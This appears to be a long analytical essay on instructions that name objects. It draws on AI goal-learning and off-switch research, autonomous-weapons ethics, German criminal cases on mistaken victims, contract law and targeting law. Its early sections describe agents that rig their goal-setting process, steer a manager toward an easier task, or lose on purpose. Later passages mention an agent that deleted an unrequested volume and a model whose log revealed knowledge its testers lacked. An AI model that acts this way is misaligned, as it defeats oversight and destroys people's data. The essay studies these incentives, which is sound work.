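The running example in the paper is a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what the first parent it asks says. Banking pays 10 and medicine pays 1. Whether the child can influence its goal depends on what the parents would answer:

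| What the parents would say | What the child's choice of parent does | The process is |
|---|---|---|
| The same thing, with banker and doctor equally likely | Nothing, since either parent reveals the same answer | Uninfluenceable |
| Each says banker or doctor with equal chance, independently | Can change the answer, but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother says banker and the father says doctor | Decides the career | Riggable |

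Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the converse holds only in part. Armstrong and colleagues prove that if the set of possible worlds is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected goals, and therefore the same best behavior.

A chess example shows why it isn't enough for a process to be unriggable. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals so that it will want the other side to win. The process is unriggable because, with or without the swap, the goal is equally likely to be a white win or a black win. But the agent still makes the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

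With a riggable process, an agent may accept a result that is worse by every goal it might have. Suppose the mother will say banker, the father will say doctor, and asking the mother loses the child 1 point whichever career follows. The child still asks her, because it gets 10 − 1 = 9 points as a banker and only 1 as a doctor. An unriggable process rules out such sacrifices.

Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple learning agents on a small grid with two parents, a pile of money and a stethoscope. In one version, both parents would answer "doctor" if asked, and the agent could work this out in advance. As long as it asked neither parent, its goal remained an even mix of the two careers, so it went for the money. It scored 4.9 by that mixed goal, but −0.1 by the goal it would have learned by asking. An agent may therefore avoid asking because it expects an answer that makes its task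 harder, a reason that the previous section's rule for asking does not include.

The remedy is to tie the goal to something the agent can't affect. Armstrong and colleagues compare three instructions about a note in an envelope. An agent that must follow what someone wrote an hour ago can only read the note. If it must follow what the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the note itself. The third instruction is to follow what someone would have written if nobody had turned the agent on, so the agent gains nothing by writing its own note.

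The engineer can use the same forms. "Delete the volumes that were unattached at nine this morning" gives the agent no reason to detach anything. Neither does "delete the volumes that would be unattached if you had done nothing". The second instruction also covers volumes that other people detach later, but it is harder to check.

These remedies have a drawback. The manager can't both keep the right to change her mind and give the agent a goal that nothing it does could affect, because, according to Armstrong and colleagues, a learning process that people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable". Their results concern ideal maximizers and simple learners on a grid of twelve squares. Today's language-model agents don't calculate the value of steering a manager in this way, so the mathematics describes an incentive but doesn't predict how often they will act on it.

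### Descriptions that lose their meaning

A description can also fail because the agent's understanding of the world has changed, even if the object hasn't. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose goal is defined in terms of one model of the world, which the agent then replaces with a better one. For example, an agent that learned classical physics might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model that doesn't contain atoms as basic objects, its goal no longer determines which states are good.

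De Blanc proposes translating the agent's new model into its old one. The translation should make the two models' predictions match as closely as possible, including their predictions of what the agent would sense. In a test, an agent believed it was in a corridor with four positions and wanted to stand at the right end. It then learned that there were five. The method matched the new right end to the old one, so the agent still aimed for the right end. The new middle position had no clear counterpart, so the method split it almost evenly between the two old middle positions.

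The corridor is an easy case, since the agent can see when it is at the end. De Blanc described the method as ad hoc and impractical for large models. A translation that is good overall may still get the one term that matters wrong. Suppose a company moves its data from separate volumes to a shared pool of disks, but still has an instruction to clear the old staging volume every Friday. The nearest equivalent to that volume may be a part of the pool that production also uses.

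In John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem*, the mismatch is between a person and the AI that is supposed to help them. People care about things they infer but don't directly observe, which statisticians call latent variables. Someone who cares about a stranger's happiness wants the stranger to be happy, not just to look happy. But what a person infers may not exist. Wentworth gives the example of someone who wants ghosts to be really happy, which leaves an AI that knows there are no ghosts with nothing to act on.

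An engineer can be in the same position. She asks the agent to delete the staging volume because her diagram shows staging and production on separate volumes, but staging has only ever been a folder on the production volume. If the agent adopts her picture, it will wrongly predict that the deletion affects only staging. If it relies on its own more accurate picture, it will find no staging volume to delete.

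For a single deletion, the agent can report that nothing fits, as in Donnellan's example of the book. This is harder when the mistaken idea is part of everything the person wants. Abram Demski, in a follow-up also called *The Pointers Problem*, uses the example of people who want to cure depression and think of it as one thing, while an AI sees only a group of symptoms that reinforce each other. The AI could adopt the cruder human model and work less effectively, or it could make people believe that depression is gone, which is not what they asked for.

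Demski doubts that a good translation always exists, and suggests that the AI use a model that, as far as the person can tell, tracks depression better than the person's own. People already rely on experts this way, as when a patient trusts a psychiatrist's diagnosis over their own impression. The engineer could likewise accept the agent's account of where staging is stored if she had good reason to think it was more reliable than her diagram. Both essays rely on argument and examples, and neither tests a system.

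### Does uncertainty make an agent leave the choice to people?

The manager example makes an agent that doesn't yet know its goal look dangerous, but researchers who study assistance games are more hopeful about such agents. In these models, an agent tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is, and learns from what the person does.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot considering an action worth U to a human. The human knows whether U is positive, but the robot doesn't. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a rational human lets it proceed when U is positive and switches it off when U is negative.

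Suppose an agent is 90% sure it has found the right volume. Deleting the right one gains 10 and deleting the wrong one loses 50. If the agent acts at once, it expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. If it waits, the human stops the bad deletion, so it expects 0.9 × 10 = 9. The difference of 5 is the (1 − p)L from the rule for asking, in the case where asking loses nothing and the answer is always right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, waiting is never worse, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks U could be either positive or negative.

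This is consistent with the manager's case, despite seeming to contradict it, because the human's choice does something different in each. In the off-switch game, U is fixed before anyone moves, so the human's decision is evidence of it. In the earlier case, the manager's choice created the goal. Suppose instead that she already needs one of the two projects, with equal odds, and that the agent earns 10 for the easy project or 4 for the other only if she needs the one it carries out. If it lets her choose freely, its expected payoff is still 7. If it talks her into the easy project, it meets her need only half the time, so its expected payoff falls by 2 to 0.5 × 10 = 5.

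An uncertain agent has a reason to protect a person's choice if it is looking for something settled beforehand, but a reason to steer her if only her choice counts. Demski doubts that human values are settled enough for the first approach to solve the problem. Values can change, so an agent told to satisfy them while still unsure what they are has an incentive to make them easier to satisfy.

Other replies question the assumptions about the agent and the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves note that a robot that is certain of U should wait only if the human never makes mistakes. They give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to an unaccompanied toddler it is taking to preschool. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's best choice depends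 on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), where the human is only partly rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty may not be enough. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds that an agent might not value learning, or might not be certain that it would learn what people prefer.

Deferring isn't always best for the human either. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Milli and others showing that when people make mistakes, an agent that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows the literal instruction. This depends on the agent having a good model of those preferences, and the overconfidence measured in language models is a reason to doubt that it does.

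The reply most relevant to choosing an object comes from within the same school. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption that the human knows everything the agent knows. In their example, a person wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The agent has obtained code that does the job, and only the agent knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

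| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the agent always asks, she has to decide without knowing which code it has. With version 1.0 installed, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. With version 2.0, it is worth +2, so she agrees. Their expected payoff is 1. It rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the agent runs the version 1.0 code without asking and asks only about the other. The best plan therefore has the agent sometimes act without her approval, even though they have exactly the same goals and she is perfectly rational.

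The obvious fix is for the agent to tell her which code it has. She would then approve only the two matching combinations, and their expected payoff would be (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if the agent can pass on everything it has observed, it loses nothing by leaving every decision to her. But giving her only somewhat more information, or allowing limited communication, can lead the agent to defer less under the best plan. Their model also assumes that asking itself does not reduce the payoff.

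What the agent includes in its question therefore matters as much as whether it asks. If it asks only "Shall I delete the old staging volume?", it repeats the engineer's own words, and she can't tell which volume it has found. If it adds the volume's ID, its size and the machine that last used it, she may notice that this isn't the volume she meant.

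## Who is responsible for a choice made under someone else's description

Suppose a commander orders a weapon to destroy any tank in a certain area. The weapon finds and destroys a tank that nobody on her side knew about. The commander gave the order but never chose this tank, so it isn't obvious whether she intended its destruction.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that whether an act is intentional depends on how one describes it. A man may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that the plank belongs to Smith. The same act is then intentional under the description "sawing a plank" but not under "sawing Smith's plank".

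Donald Davidson used the same idea in *Agency* (1971) to argue that an act is a person's own if it is intentional under at least one description. In one of his examples, a naval officer fires a torpedo at a ship he takes for the Tirpitz and sinks the Bismarck. He does not intend to sink the Bismarck, but sinking it is still his action because it is the same act as his attempt to sink the Tirpitz, which is intentional.

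The commander's order expresses an intention about every tank in the area. With ∀x for "for every x":

I intend that ∀x (x is a tank in this area → the weapon destroys x)

The tank by the bridge is in the area, so the order covers it. But that doesn't mean she had an intention about that tank in particular, since she didn't know it existed. She intended it to be destroyed under the description "a tank in this area", but not under "the tank by the bridge".

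This gives her little excuse. If somebody told her about the tank by the bridge, she would count its destruction as a success. A side effect is different, because she might foresee damage to the bridge and regret it.

### Three results of the same order

The commander's position changes if the weapon destroys something she didn't want destroyed, and it matters why that happened.

| Result | "Destroy any tank in this area" | "Delete the old staging volume" |
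|---|---|---|
| Wanted fit: the object fits the description and is what the principal wanted | An enemy tank | The volume the engineer had in mind |
| Misfit: the object doesn't fit the description | A bulldozer | A production volume |
| Unwanted fit: the object fits the description but is not what the principal had in mind | A tank that her own side captured that morning | An older staging volume that another team still uses |

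In a misfit, the matching went wrong, though the description may have been good, so an investigator would start with the weapon's recognizer. After an unwanted fit, the investigator would start with the wording of the order, because the weapon correctly matched a description that left something out. For example, the commander said "any tank" but meant enemy tanks.

An agent can take something that fits the principal's description and still be wrong only if she meant something narrower than her words. If she meant whatever fits the description, which Donnellan called the attributive use, she may be dismayed by the result but can't say that the agent took the wrong thing.

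The deletion at PocketOS falls outside the table, because nobody there had asked for a deletion under any description.

### The responsibility-gap argument

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that some machines cause harm for which nobody is responsible. He was writing about machines that learn by interacting with their surroundings. As Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, summarizes the argument, such machines will inevitably make mistakes in operation, and nobody can trace those mistakes back to the developers or users. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007. Set out as premises and conclusions, the two arguments run roughly as follows:

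1. A person is responsible for a harmful choice only if that person could foresee or control it.
2. The makers and users of a learning machine cannot foresee or control each choice it makes.
3. So neither the makers nor the users are responsible for such a choice when it causes harm.
4. The machine is not responsible either, because nobody can justly hold a machine to account.
5. So nobody is responsible.
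6. Fighting a war justly requires that somebody be responsible for each wrongful killing.
7. So it is wrong to use such weapons.

Matthias ended with a dilemma after step 5. Society can either use these machines and accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm, or give up the machines and their benefits. Sparrow added the last two steps.

The first premise is too strong if it means that a person must foresee the particular choice to be responsible for it. Someone who fires a rifle blindly into the air can't foresee where the bullet will land, but is clearly to blame if it kills somebody. On this reading, nobody who used late binding would ever be responsible for its results, even someone who laid a landmine. If the premise means instead that a person must foresee the kind of choice, then the second premise is false for many machines. A commander can know that a weapon sometimes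 mistakes bulldozers for tanks without knowing which bulldozer it will hit. The argument still works for mistakes of a kind that nobody could reasonably have expected.

Sparrow also relied on the claim that if an agent acts autonomously, "it is not possible to hold anyone else responsible for its actions". Schieman replies in *The Soldier’s Share* that by this standard no soldier has ever acted autonomously, since soldiers serve the ends of a political community and share responsibility with those who direct them.

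Schieman's main example is Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who, with others from his platoon, raped a fourteen-year-old girl and murdered her and her family. At an earlier mental-health screening, Green had said four times that he wanted to kill Iraqis. His leaders kept him on duty anyway, and Schieman holds them morally at fault for that. By the same reasoning, a commander who sends out a weapon despite evidence that it can't tell soldiers from civilians is to blame for what it does.

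But Schieman also says that Green's blame is more or less independent of his leaders' blame. If so, replacing Green with a machine would remove his blame without changing theirs, which is the loss that worries Sparrow. Schieman answers that the machine is a tool, so responsibility for the killing it does falls on the people who decided what to delegate to it. They would need more foresight and competence than commanders have needed before.

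### Limits set before the launch

Nathan Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, rejects the premise that users lack control. Wood (2026) defends weapons that nobody can guide or stop after launch, provided their users set suitable limits beforehand. A thermostat, for example, turns the heating on and off by itself, but the person who set it still controls the temperature.

Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between two "loops". In the policy loop, people define the rules the weapon follows, and in the firing loop, the weapon carries them out. According to Wood, control over the policy loop is enough if the users understand the weapon well.

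The main example is a weapon that recognizes tanks by radar, engine noise and ground vibrations. It can tell tanks from cars, but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machines. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or send it at night when farmers are indoors. Suppose she wants to destroy every armored vehicle in grid square D-14, takes such precautions and launches the weapon. In Wood's view, the weapon extends her will, and she is the author of what it does. If it hits a bulldozer despite the precautions, she still controlled it, just as a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which the enemy is firing controls the grenade, even though he knows civilians may be inside.

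This reply works best for wanted fits. The commander never chose the individual vehicles in D-14, but she set out to achieve their destruction. The reply also covers misfits of a known kind, such as the bulldozer, because she accepted that risk when she launched the weapon.

The reply is weaker when the users don't understand the agent. Wood requires competent users and rules out weapons that go on learning in the field, so the reply doesn't cover every machine Matthias had in mind. Many people who use software agents also wouldn't meet the competence requirement. The founder of PocketOS didn't know that the token on his disk could delete volumes, so he could hardly have set limits that took this into account.

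Unwanted fits raise another difficulty. The tank that the commander's own side captured that morning is an armored vehicle in D-14, so the weapon that destroys it follows her instruction exactly. Wood can say that she controlled the weapon, but it extended her will only as she had worded it, and she would have desperately wanted to stop the strike.

### Who performs the attack

Davidson's officer fired the torpedo himself. When a weapon selects the target, someone might object that the attack is not the commander's act. Paola Gaeta, a professor of international law in Geneva, examines this objection as it applies to war crimes.

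Criminal lawyers separate the physical side of a crime from the mental side. The physical side of attacking civilians consists of the act of directing an attack and the circumstance that its object is civilian. Gaeta argues that the person who uses the weapon performs the act, even though an algorithm identifies, selects and engages the target. This is true even if the weapon hit civilians because it malfunctioned, just as it is with an ordinary weapon.

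Gaeta's analysis is most useful for misfits, because it removes the defense that the machine did it. What remains is what the user knew and intended, and courts have set different standards for that:

- The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia seems to have required intention only for the act of attacking. In its *Galić* judgment of 2003, it was enough that the attacker should have been aware that the victims were civilians.
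- The rules of the International Criminal Court require intention for both the act and the circumstance.

A commander who carelessly sent a tank-hunting weapon to a building site might be guilty under the first standard but not under the second. If she knew of the danger and sent it anyway, her guilt under the second standard would depend on whether "intention" includes accepting a known risk. Gaeta cites work by Marta Bo that treats this as an open choice.

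The state may be responsible even if no individual is guilty of a crime. International law treats what a state's armed forces do as the state's own conduct, and Gaeta argues that this holds whatever weapon they use. Bérénice Boutin disagrees about fully autonomous weapons, arguing that the link between any person's conduct and the breach may be too weak. Gaeta answers that this is a mistake about what counts as an act of the state. If Gaeta is right, victims of a misfit can claim compensation from the state. That would probably not satisfy Sparrow, who wanted a person to blame.

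The programmers are harder to hold criminally responsible. Gaeta thinks they usually can't commit war crimes, since they work in peacetime and their work has no connection to a particular conflict. Bo argues that they can, if they could foresee that the weapon's use would result in a crime.

Gaeta also mentions a case outside war, in which a California court convicted a Tesla driver over a 2019 crash that killed two people. The car was on Autopilot when it ran a red light. Autopilot requires the driver to stay alert, so it mattered little whether the driver or the car was steering. An agent that works through the night has no one supervising it as a driver would, so a prosecutor would have to show that somebody was at fault before it started.

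### When several people shaped the choice

Often no single person causes an unwanted fit. In the case of the captured tank, the commander may have written the order the evening before, the unit that took the tank may have been slow to report the capture, and the officer who keeps the list of friendly vehicles may have been asleep. Each did something ordinary, and together they caused the weapon to destroy their own side's tank.

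Miller (2025) offers two ideas for such cases, one of which is joint responsibility. In Miller's example, an analyst studies a drone's video and judges that a man is burying a bomb, and an operator then fires. Both aim for the man to die only if he is burying a bomb, and neither could achieve this alone. Each is therefore responsible for their own part, and they are jointly responsible for the death. Two machines in the same jobs could produce the same result, but they would share no responsibility for it because neither can be morally responsible.

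Miller's other idea is institutional responsibility, which people have because of the jobs they hold. If an army makes one officer responsible for keeping the list of friendly vehicles current, that officer is answerable when the list is out of date. An institution can therefore close some responsibility gaps by redesigning jobs, but only before anything goes wrong, because a job created after an accident makes nobody responsible for that accident.

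For software agents, institutional responsibility is likely to matter more than joint responsibility. Suppose a colleague moved the customer invoices onto the old staging volume in March, and the engineer's agent deleted the volume in June. The colleague knew nothing about the deletion and shared no aim with the engineer, so the two did not act jointly in Miller's sense. But if it was somebody's job to keep the volumes' labels accurate, that person failed to do it.

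Miller and Wood disagree about what this should mean for weapons. Miller would prohibit weapons that nobody can override after launch, and would allow some that a person can override, under strict conditions.

### The wrong victim

Courts have long had to judge people who described a victim and left someone else to find him. German judges and scholars have argued about such cases since the 19th century. They use two Latin terms for attacks on the wrong person. In an *error in persona*, the attacker hits the person he aims at but is mistaken about who that person is. In an *aberratio ictus*, he aims at one person and hits another, for instance because the bullet strays.

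A killer who mistakes his victim for someone else has no defense, because the law forbids killing any person and he still meant to kill the person in front of him. When a shot misses its target and kills someone else, most German lawyers say that the attacker did not kill that person intentionally. In their view, he is guilty of the attempted killing of the intended victim and perhaps of the negligent killing of the person he hit.

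In the Rose-Rosahl case, which Prussia's highest court decided in 1859, Rosahl persuaded Rose to shoot a man named Schliebe. Rose waited in ambush and, at dusk, mistook a man named Harnisch for Schliebe and killed him. Rose was plainly a murderer, but Rosahl's case was harder because he had never wanted Harnisch dead, and from his point of view Rose had missed the target, like a stray bullet. The court convicted Rosahl as well. Teaching notes from Universität Bonn give what is still the prevailing view, that a mistake that doesn't excuse the killer doesn't excuse the instigator either, unless events took a course outside ordinary experience.

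Germany's Federal Court of Justice returned to the problem in 1990, in the farm-heir case (*Hoferbenfall*). A farmer hired a man to kill his son, the heir to the farm. He described the son's appearance and habits, showed the man a photograph, and chose the stable for the killing. A neighbor of similar build came in, carrying a bag as the son usually did, and the hired man shot him. The court held the father liable for instigating murder because the mix-up was foreseeable from general experience.

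The father had given the hired man a fairly good description of his son. The neighbor who became the victim was not the son, but he matched nearly all of the description, so he was something between a misfit and an unwanted fit.

To reach this result, the court relied on its own 1958 judgment in what is known as the pursuer case. Dehne-Niemann retells the case in slightly simplified form in *Zum fünfzigjährigen Jubiläum des „Verfolgerfalls“ (BGHSt 11, 268)*. Two burglars had agreed to shoot at anyone who chased them. As they fled in the dark, one of them mistook the other for a pursuer and shot him in the arm. The court upheld the wounded man's conviction for attempted murder, although he was the person his partner had tried to kill. Scheffler (1992) records in *Der Verfolger-Fall* that Günter Spendel called the result "downright grotesque".

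Wilfried Küper gives the main defense of the 1958 judgment. He argues that the burglars' plan left each of them to decide on the spot whether somebody was a pursuer, so mistakes in applying the plan were part of it, "pre-programmed, so to speak". Dehne-Niemann objects that the burglars had agreed to shoot at real pursuers. A man who wrongly believes he is following the plan is still outside it, and his belief can't make his partner responsible for the shot.

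Küper and Dehne-Niemann disagree about what a principal is responsible for when she gives a description. Küper holds that she is responsible for whatever a sensible person might choose in trying to follow it, while Dehne-Niemann holds that she is responsible only for a choice that actually fits it.

### The arsonist with the wrong address

In BGH (2024), the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) applied these rules to a case that resembles that of a software agent given a bad identifier. The defendant suspected that a man had informed on him to the police. He asked B., an acquaintance from prison, to burn down the garage at the man's family farmstead.

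The defendant showed B. the farmstead from a moving car, in the dark and only for a moment. He told B. the exact address but also sent a screenshot that showed number 3 instead of 10. An online map led B. and two others to a property 500 meters away. They set fire to the garage there, and the owner put the fire out.

The next day the defendant saw that the farmstead was undamaged, although B. had told him in person that the job was done. He told B. to deal with the garage again. B. went back to the same wrong property, set another fire, and reported "it is accomplished". The defendant checked, again found no damage, and only then had B. show him where the fires had been. He slapped B., drove him to the farmstead and told him to burn "this house". The third fire destroyed the barns and caused €1.6 million in damage.

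The defendant was liable for instigating all three fires. The BGH reasoned that the two properties were legally equivalent, since each had a garage from which fire could spread to a home. B.'s mistake was also well within ordinary experience. The defendant had knowingly given up control of events, and he had created the risk of confusion himself with the brief look in the dark and the wrong address.

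The defendant's order contained two descriptions, the place he had shown B. and the address in the screenshot, and they led to different houses. B. followed the address, so the house he burned was close to an unwanted fit under the address and a misfit under what B. had seen from the car. After the first fire, the defendant learned that his target was undamaged, but he repeated the order without asking where B. had been, and B. made the same mistake again.

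The case also bears on the best-known objection to the Rose-Rosahl rule, popularized by Karl Binding. According to teaching notes from Universität Tübingen (2025), if the hired man notices his mistake and then also kills the intended victim, the instigator would have to answer for both killings, although he wanted only one. That seems unfair, and it would be more so if the hired man made several mistakes.

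Here the right target did burn, after two fires that hit the wrong one, and the defendant was held responsible for all three. But the court could point to a new request before each fire. After the first and second, B. and the others believed they had finished, and they would have done nothing more if the defendant hadn't pressed them. The court did not have to decide what happens when the executor notices a mistake and carries on without a new order. A software agent might well do that. For example, it might delete one volume, find that the storage bill hasn't changed, and go on to delete the next.

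The comparison with AI agents fails in two ways. First, an instigator is liable for somebody else's crime, and an AI agent can't commit one, so a German court would probably have to treat the principal as acting herself, with the agent as her tool. Second, the court would then have to decide whether the agent's wrong choice is more like a killer's mistake about identity or a stray bullet, and the older cases don't settle that for a tool.

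The other difference is that the German defendants wanted something that the law forbids for any victim, so one garage was equivalent to another. The objects of a lawful order seldom are. An army may destroy an enemy tank but not a farmer's bulldozer, and Anthropic's testers were free to attack their fictional company but not the real one with the same name. In German law, someone who shoots at what he takes for a scarecrow and kills a person lacks the intention to kill and is at most negligent. The same would apply to a commander who honestly believed that her weapon was attacking tanks. The rule in the German defendants' cases would apply more directly to a criminal who tells an agent to break into one company's network and learns that it has broken into another's.

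### The wine carton

A booby trap is closer to an AI agent than a hired man is, because no second offender carries out the plan. In BGH (2025), the defendant wanted to injure, and perhaps kill, his wife's former lover. He built a magnesium-powder firebomb that would go off when someone lifted it, and disguised it as a carton of wine. During the night before March 8, 2024, he left it on the pavement in front of the driver's door of the man's car. He knew the man's band was playing that day and expected him to move the carton before driving off.

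At about 6:30 in the morning, a neighbor walking his dog noticed the carton and lifted it slightly. He suffered burns to about a quarter of his body and will probably never work in his trade again. The trial court sentenced the defendant to eleven and a half years for attempted murder and other crimes.

On appeal, the BGH had to decide whether the bomb had gone astray, like a bullet, or whether the defendant had merely been mistaken about who would lift it. It ruled that he had made a mistake about identity. The attack happened as he had planned, when somebody lifted a carton that anyone could reach. By choosing this device and placing it there, he had indirectly picked out the victim. The neighbor had not intended to use the car, but this made no legal difference.

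The trial court had also found that the defendant foresaw and accepted that a passer-by might lift the carton. The BGH didn't decide whether the evidence supported that finding, because its ruling didn't depend on it.

Critics of the decision fear that the court's approach makes too many unplanned injuries intentional. Akte Recht's *Die Abgrenzung zwischen Error in persona und aberratio ictus bei mittelbarer Individualisierung*, a case note in a series from the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, describes a different test, based on whether the victim was within the spread of the risk that the attacker created. According to the note, it is doubtful that a passer-by meets this test, since the defendant had a particular man in mind and the neighbor picked up the carton on his own initiative.

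The defendant thought of his victim as his wife's former lover, but the switch responded to whoever lifted the carton. The court held him to the second description. Its reasoning should apply best to unwanted fits, in which the device works as designed but the design is broader than the purpose, as when a landmine kills a farmer.

It carries over less well to misfits. The carton made no comparisons, so it couldn't make a mistake. If a weapon meant to recognize tanks attacks a bulldozer, it has not carried out the plan as its user imagined it, because recognizing tanks was part of the plan. A defense lawyer could argue that this is like a stray bullet after all. The finding that the BGH left open may then become decisive. A user who has seen test results showing how often an agent chooses the wrong object will find it hard to deny foreseeing such a mistake, though a prosecutor would still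 have to prove that she accepted it.

### Whose knowledge counts when programs make contracts

In the cases so far, a court could ask a person what he was thinking when he acted. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 decision of Singapore's Court of Appeal, two programs made the deals, and no person was thinking about them at the time.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with an automated program. B2C2's programmer had set the program to offer ether for sale at ten bitcoin each whenever it couldn't get enough market data. That was about 250 times the market price of about 0.04 bitcoin.

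In April 2017, a fault in Quoine's systems left the exchange with hardly any offers besides B2C2's. The exchange's software classified certain customers who had traded with borrowed money as unable to cover their debts, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's fallback price. Quoine discovered the trades the next day and reversed them, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the trades were void for mistake. In Singapore, as in England, a party can escape a contract if it was mistaken about an important term and the other side knew this. So the court had to decide whose knowledge counts when a program acted for the other side. The majority looked to the programmer, because the programs were deterministic and did only what their programmers had told them to do. They asked whether, between the writing of the program and the making of the contract, the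 programmer knew that only somebody who was mistaken would accept such an offer, and meant to profit from it.

The court found that he had not known this, and B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract by four votes to one. The majority also held that the mistake was about how the exchange worked, not the terms of the trades. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would think on learning of the trades. In his view, such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

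B2C2's program used late binding, because its offer was open to anyone who would pay ten bitcoin and the exchange's software supplied the buyers. The majority's rule partly protects a principal from such surprises. It also prevents her from escaping responsibility by ignoring what happens after she starts the program, because what she learns before the contract is formed still counts.

The rule is hard to apply to an agent that runs on a language model. Nobody wrote down how the agent will choose, so there may be no programmer whose expectations cover the choice. The company that trained the model doesn't know about the deal, and the person who gave the instruction may not understand how the model works. The agent may also choose differently on another run, whereas the majority relied on B2C2's program being unable to do so. Lord Mance's approach would be easier to use because it doesn't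 depend on finding a real person who knew.

An agent may also have evidence that no person has seen. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, the model recognized that the company it was attacking was real and wrote this in its log, while the testers still believed the model had no internet access. A court that counted only what people knew would have to treat the attack as an honest mistake until somebody read the log.

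## What the law of targeting requires when a weapon chooses the target

The law of armed conflict requires people to check a target before they attack it. The rule is in Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that "the objectives to be attacked" are military objectives, and not civilians, civilian objects or anything under special protection, such as a hospital. Sari notes that the duty is also customary international law, so it binds countries that are not parties to the treaty, such as the United States.

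People who launch a search-and-attack weapon don't know which object it will attack. Lawyers therefore disagree about when these people must verify the target and whether the weapon can do some of the verifying.

### The four parts of the duty

In the Lieber Institute post, Sari divides the duty into four parts. Suppose a commander hears that a rocket launcher is behind a barn.

1. Gathering information: she sends a drone to film the place.
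2. Assessing its reliability: she asks how sharp the film is and how old.
3. Legal characterization: she decides whether such an object is a military objective. A rocket launcher is one by its nature. A school isn't, but it can become one through its use, for instance if soldiers fire from it.
4. Individuation: she confirms that the object she is about to hit is the launcher she has just assessed.

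Binding becomes a legal matter when a weapon picks out an individual object to attack. Knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives doesn't establish whether a sensor has detected a launcher or, in Sari's example, an ice-cream van. Sari argues that the legal duty always concerns the particular object. Norway's military manual, for example, requires attackers to locate "the right person" in a planned attack, and the US manual requires confirmation that the object of attack is the intended target.

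The duty doesn't require certainty. In the appeal of Radovan Karadžić, the Bosnian Serb leader, the judges asked what the attacker could reasonably have believed about the specific object, given the information available. Attacking the wrong object by mistake is therefore not in itself a breach.

As Sari describes, NATO's procedure for planned attacks divides the four parts among many people. Political leaders decide which kinds of target may be attacked. Analysts find and describe candidates, and others check whether the intelligence is accurate and current. Reviewers then decide whether each candidate is a lawful military objective, and commanders rank the ones that pass. Just before the strike, the crew must confirm that the object in front of it is the approved target. When a target turns up unexpectedly, the staff apply the same criteria faster and less formally.

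Even when people choose the target, the last step is to identify the particular object to attack, which may happen long after the legal review. A Harpy makes this final check itself, but it can compare what it finds only with a library of radar types, not with an approved target.

### The Red Cross: before activation

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect victims of war and promotes the law of armed conflict, argues in a 2026 paper summarized by Sari that only people can determine whether an attack is lawful, and that these determinations "cannot be delegated to machine processes". Because nobody intervenes once someone activates an autonomous weapon, the ICRC holds that people must make these determinations before activation.

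The ICRC treats each strike as an attack that began when the user activated the weapon. At that moment, the user must be satisfied that every possible strike will be lawful, whatever triggers it, throughout the area and the period of operation:

∀x (the weapon could strike x → striking x would be lawful)

This becomes harder to satisfy as the weapon makes more strikes. If each strike independently has a 99% chance of being lawful, the chance that all of them are lawful is about 90% for ten strikes and 61% for fifty. It also becomes harder the longer the weapon operates. Suppose a civilian vehicle that the weapon would mistake for a target enters the area at random moments, once every ten hours on average. The chance that at least one arrives is 2.5% in fifteen minutes but 45% in six hours.

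The ICRC wants strict limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the situations of use. In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) also recommends prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to objects that are military objectives by nature. The second restriction makes the user's judgment much easier, because a rocket launcher remains a military objective wherever it goes, while a school's status can depend on who is inside at the time. A person's status can change even faster, since a soldier who surrenders is no longer a lawful target.

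### Sari: not until the weapon has found something

Sari replies that nobody can complete the duty at activation, because there is not yet an object to single out. With a Harpy, people can characterize the target legally beforehand, but nobody can confirm that a particular emitter is a hostile radar until the weapon detects it, and then only the weapon is there to do it.

Other duties also cannot be carried out until the possible targets are known. An attacker may not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and both the harm and the advantage depend on what the target is and what surrounds it. If several targets would bring a similar advantage, the attacker must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least, which requires knowing what the options are.

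Sari also finds a conflict within the ICRC's paper. The ICRC agrees with an earlier study that an attacker may not simply classify objects as military objectives in advance, because that would make the duty to keep checking meaningless. It also says that people must keep gathering and analyzing information during an attack, as far as feasible. But if the attack begins at activation and no person intervenes afterwards, only the weapon can gather and analyze that information.

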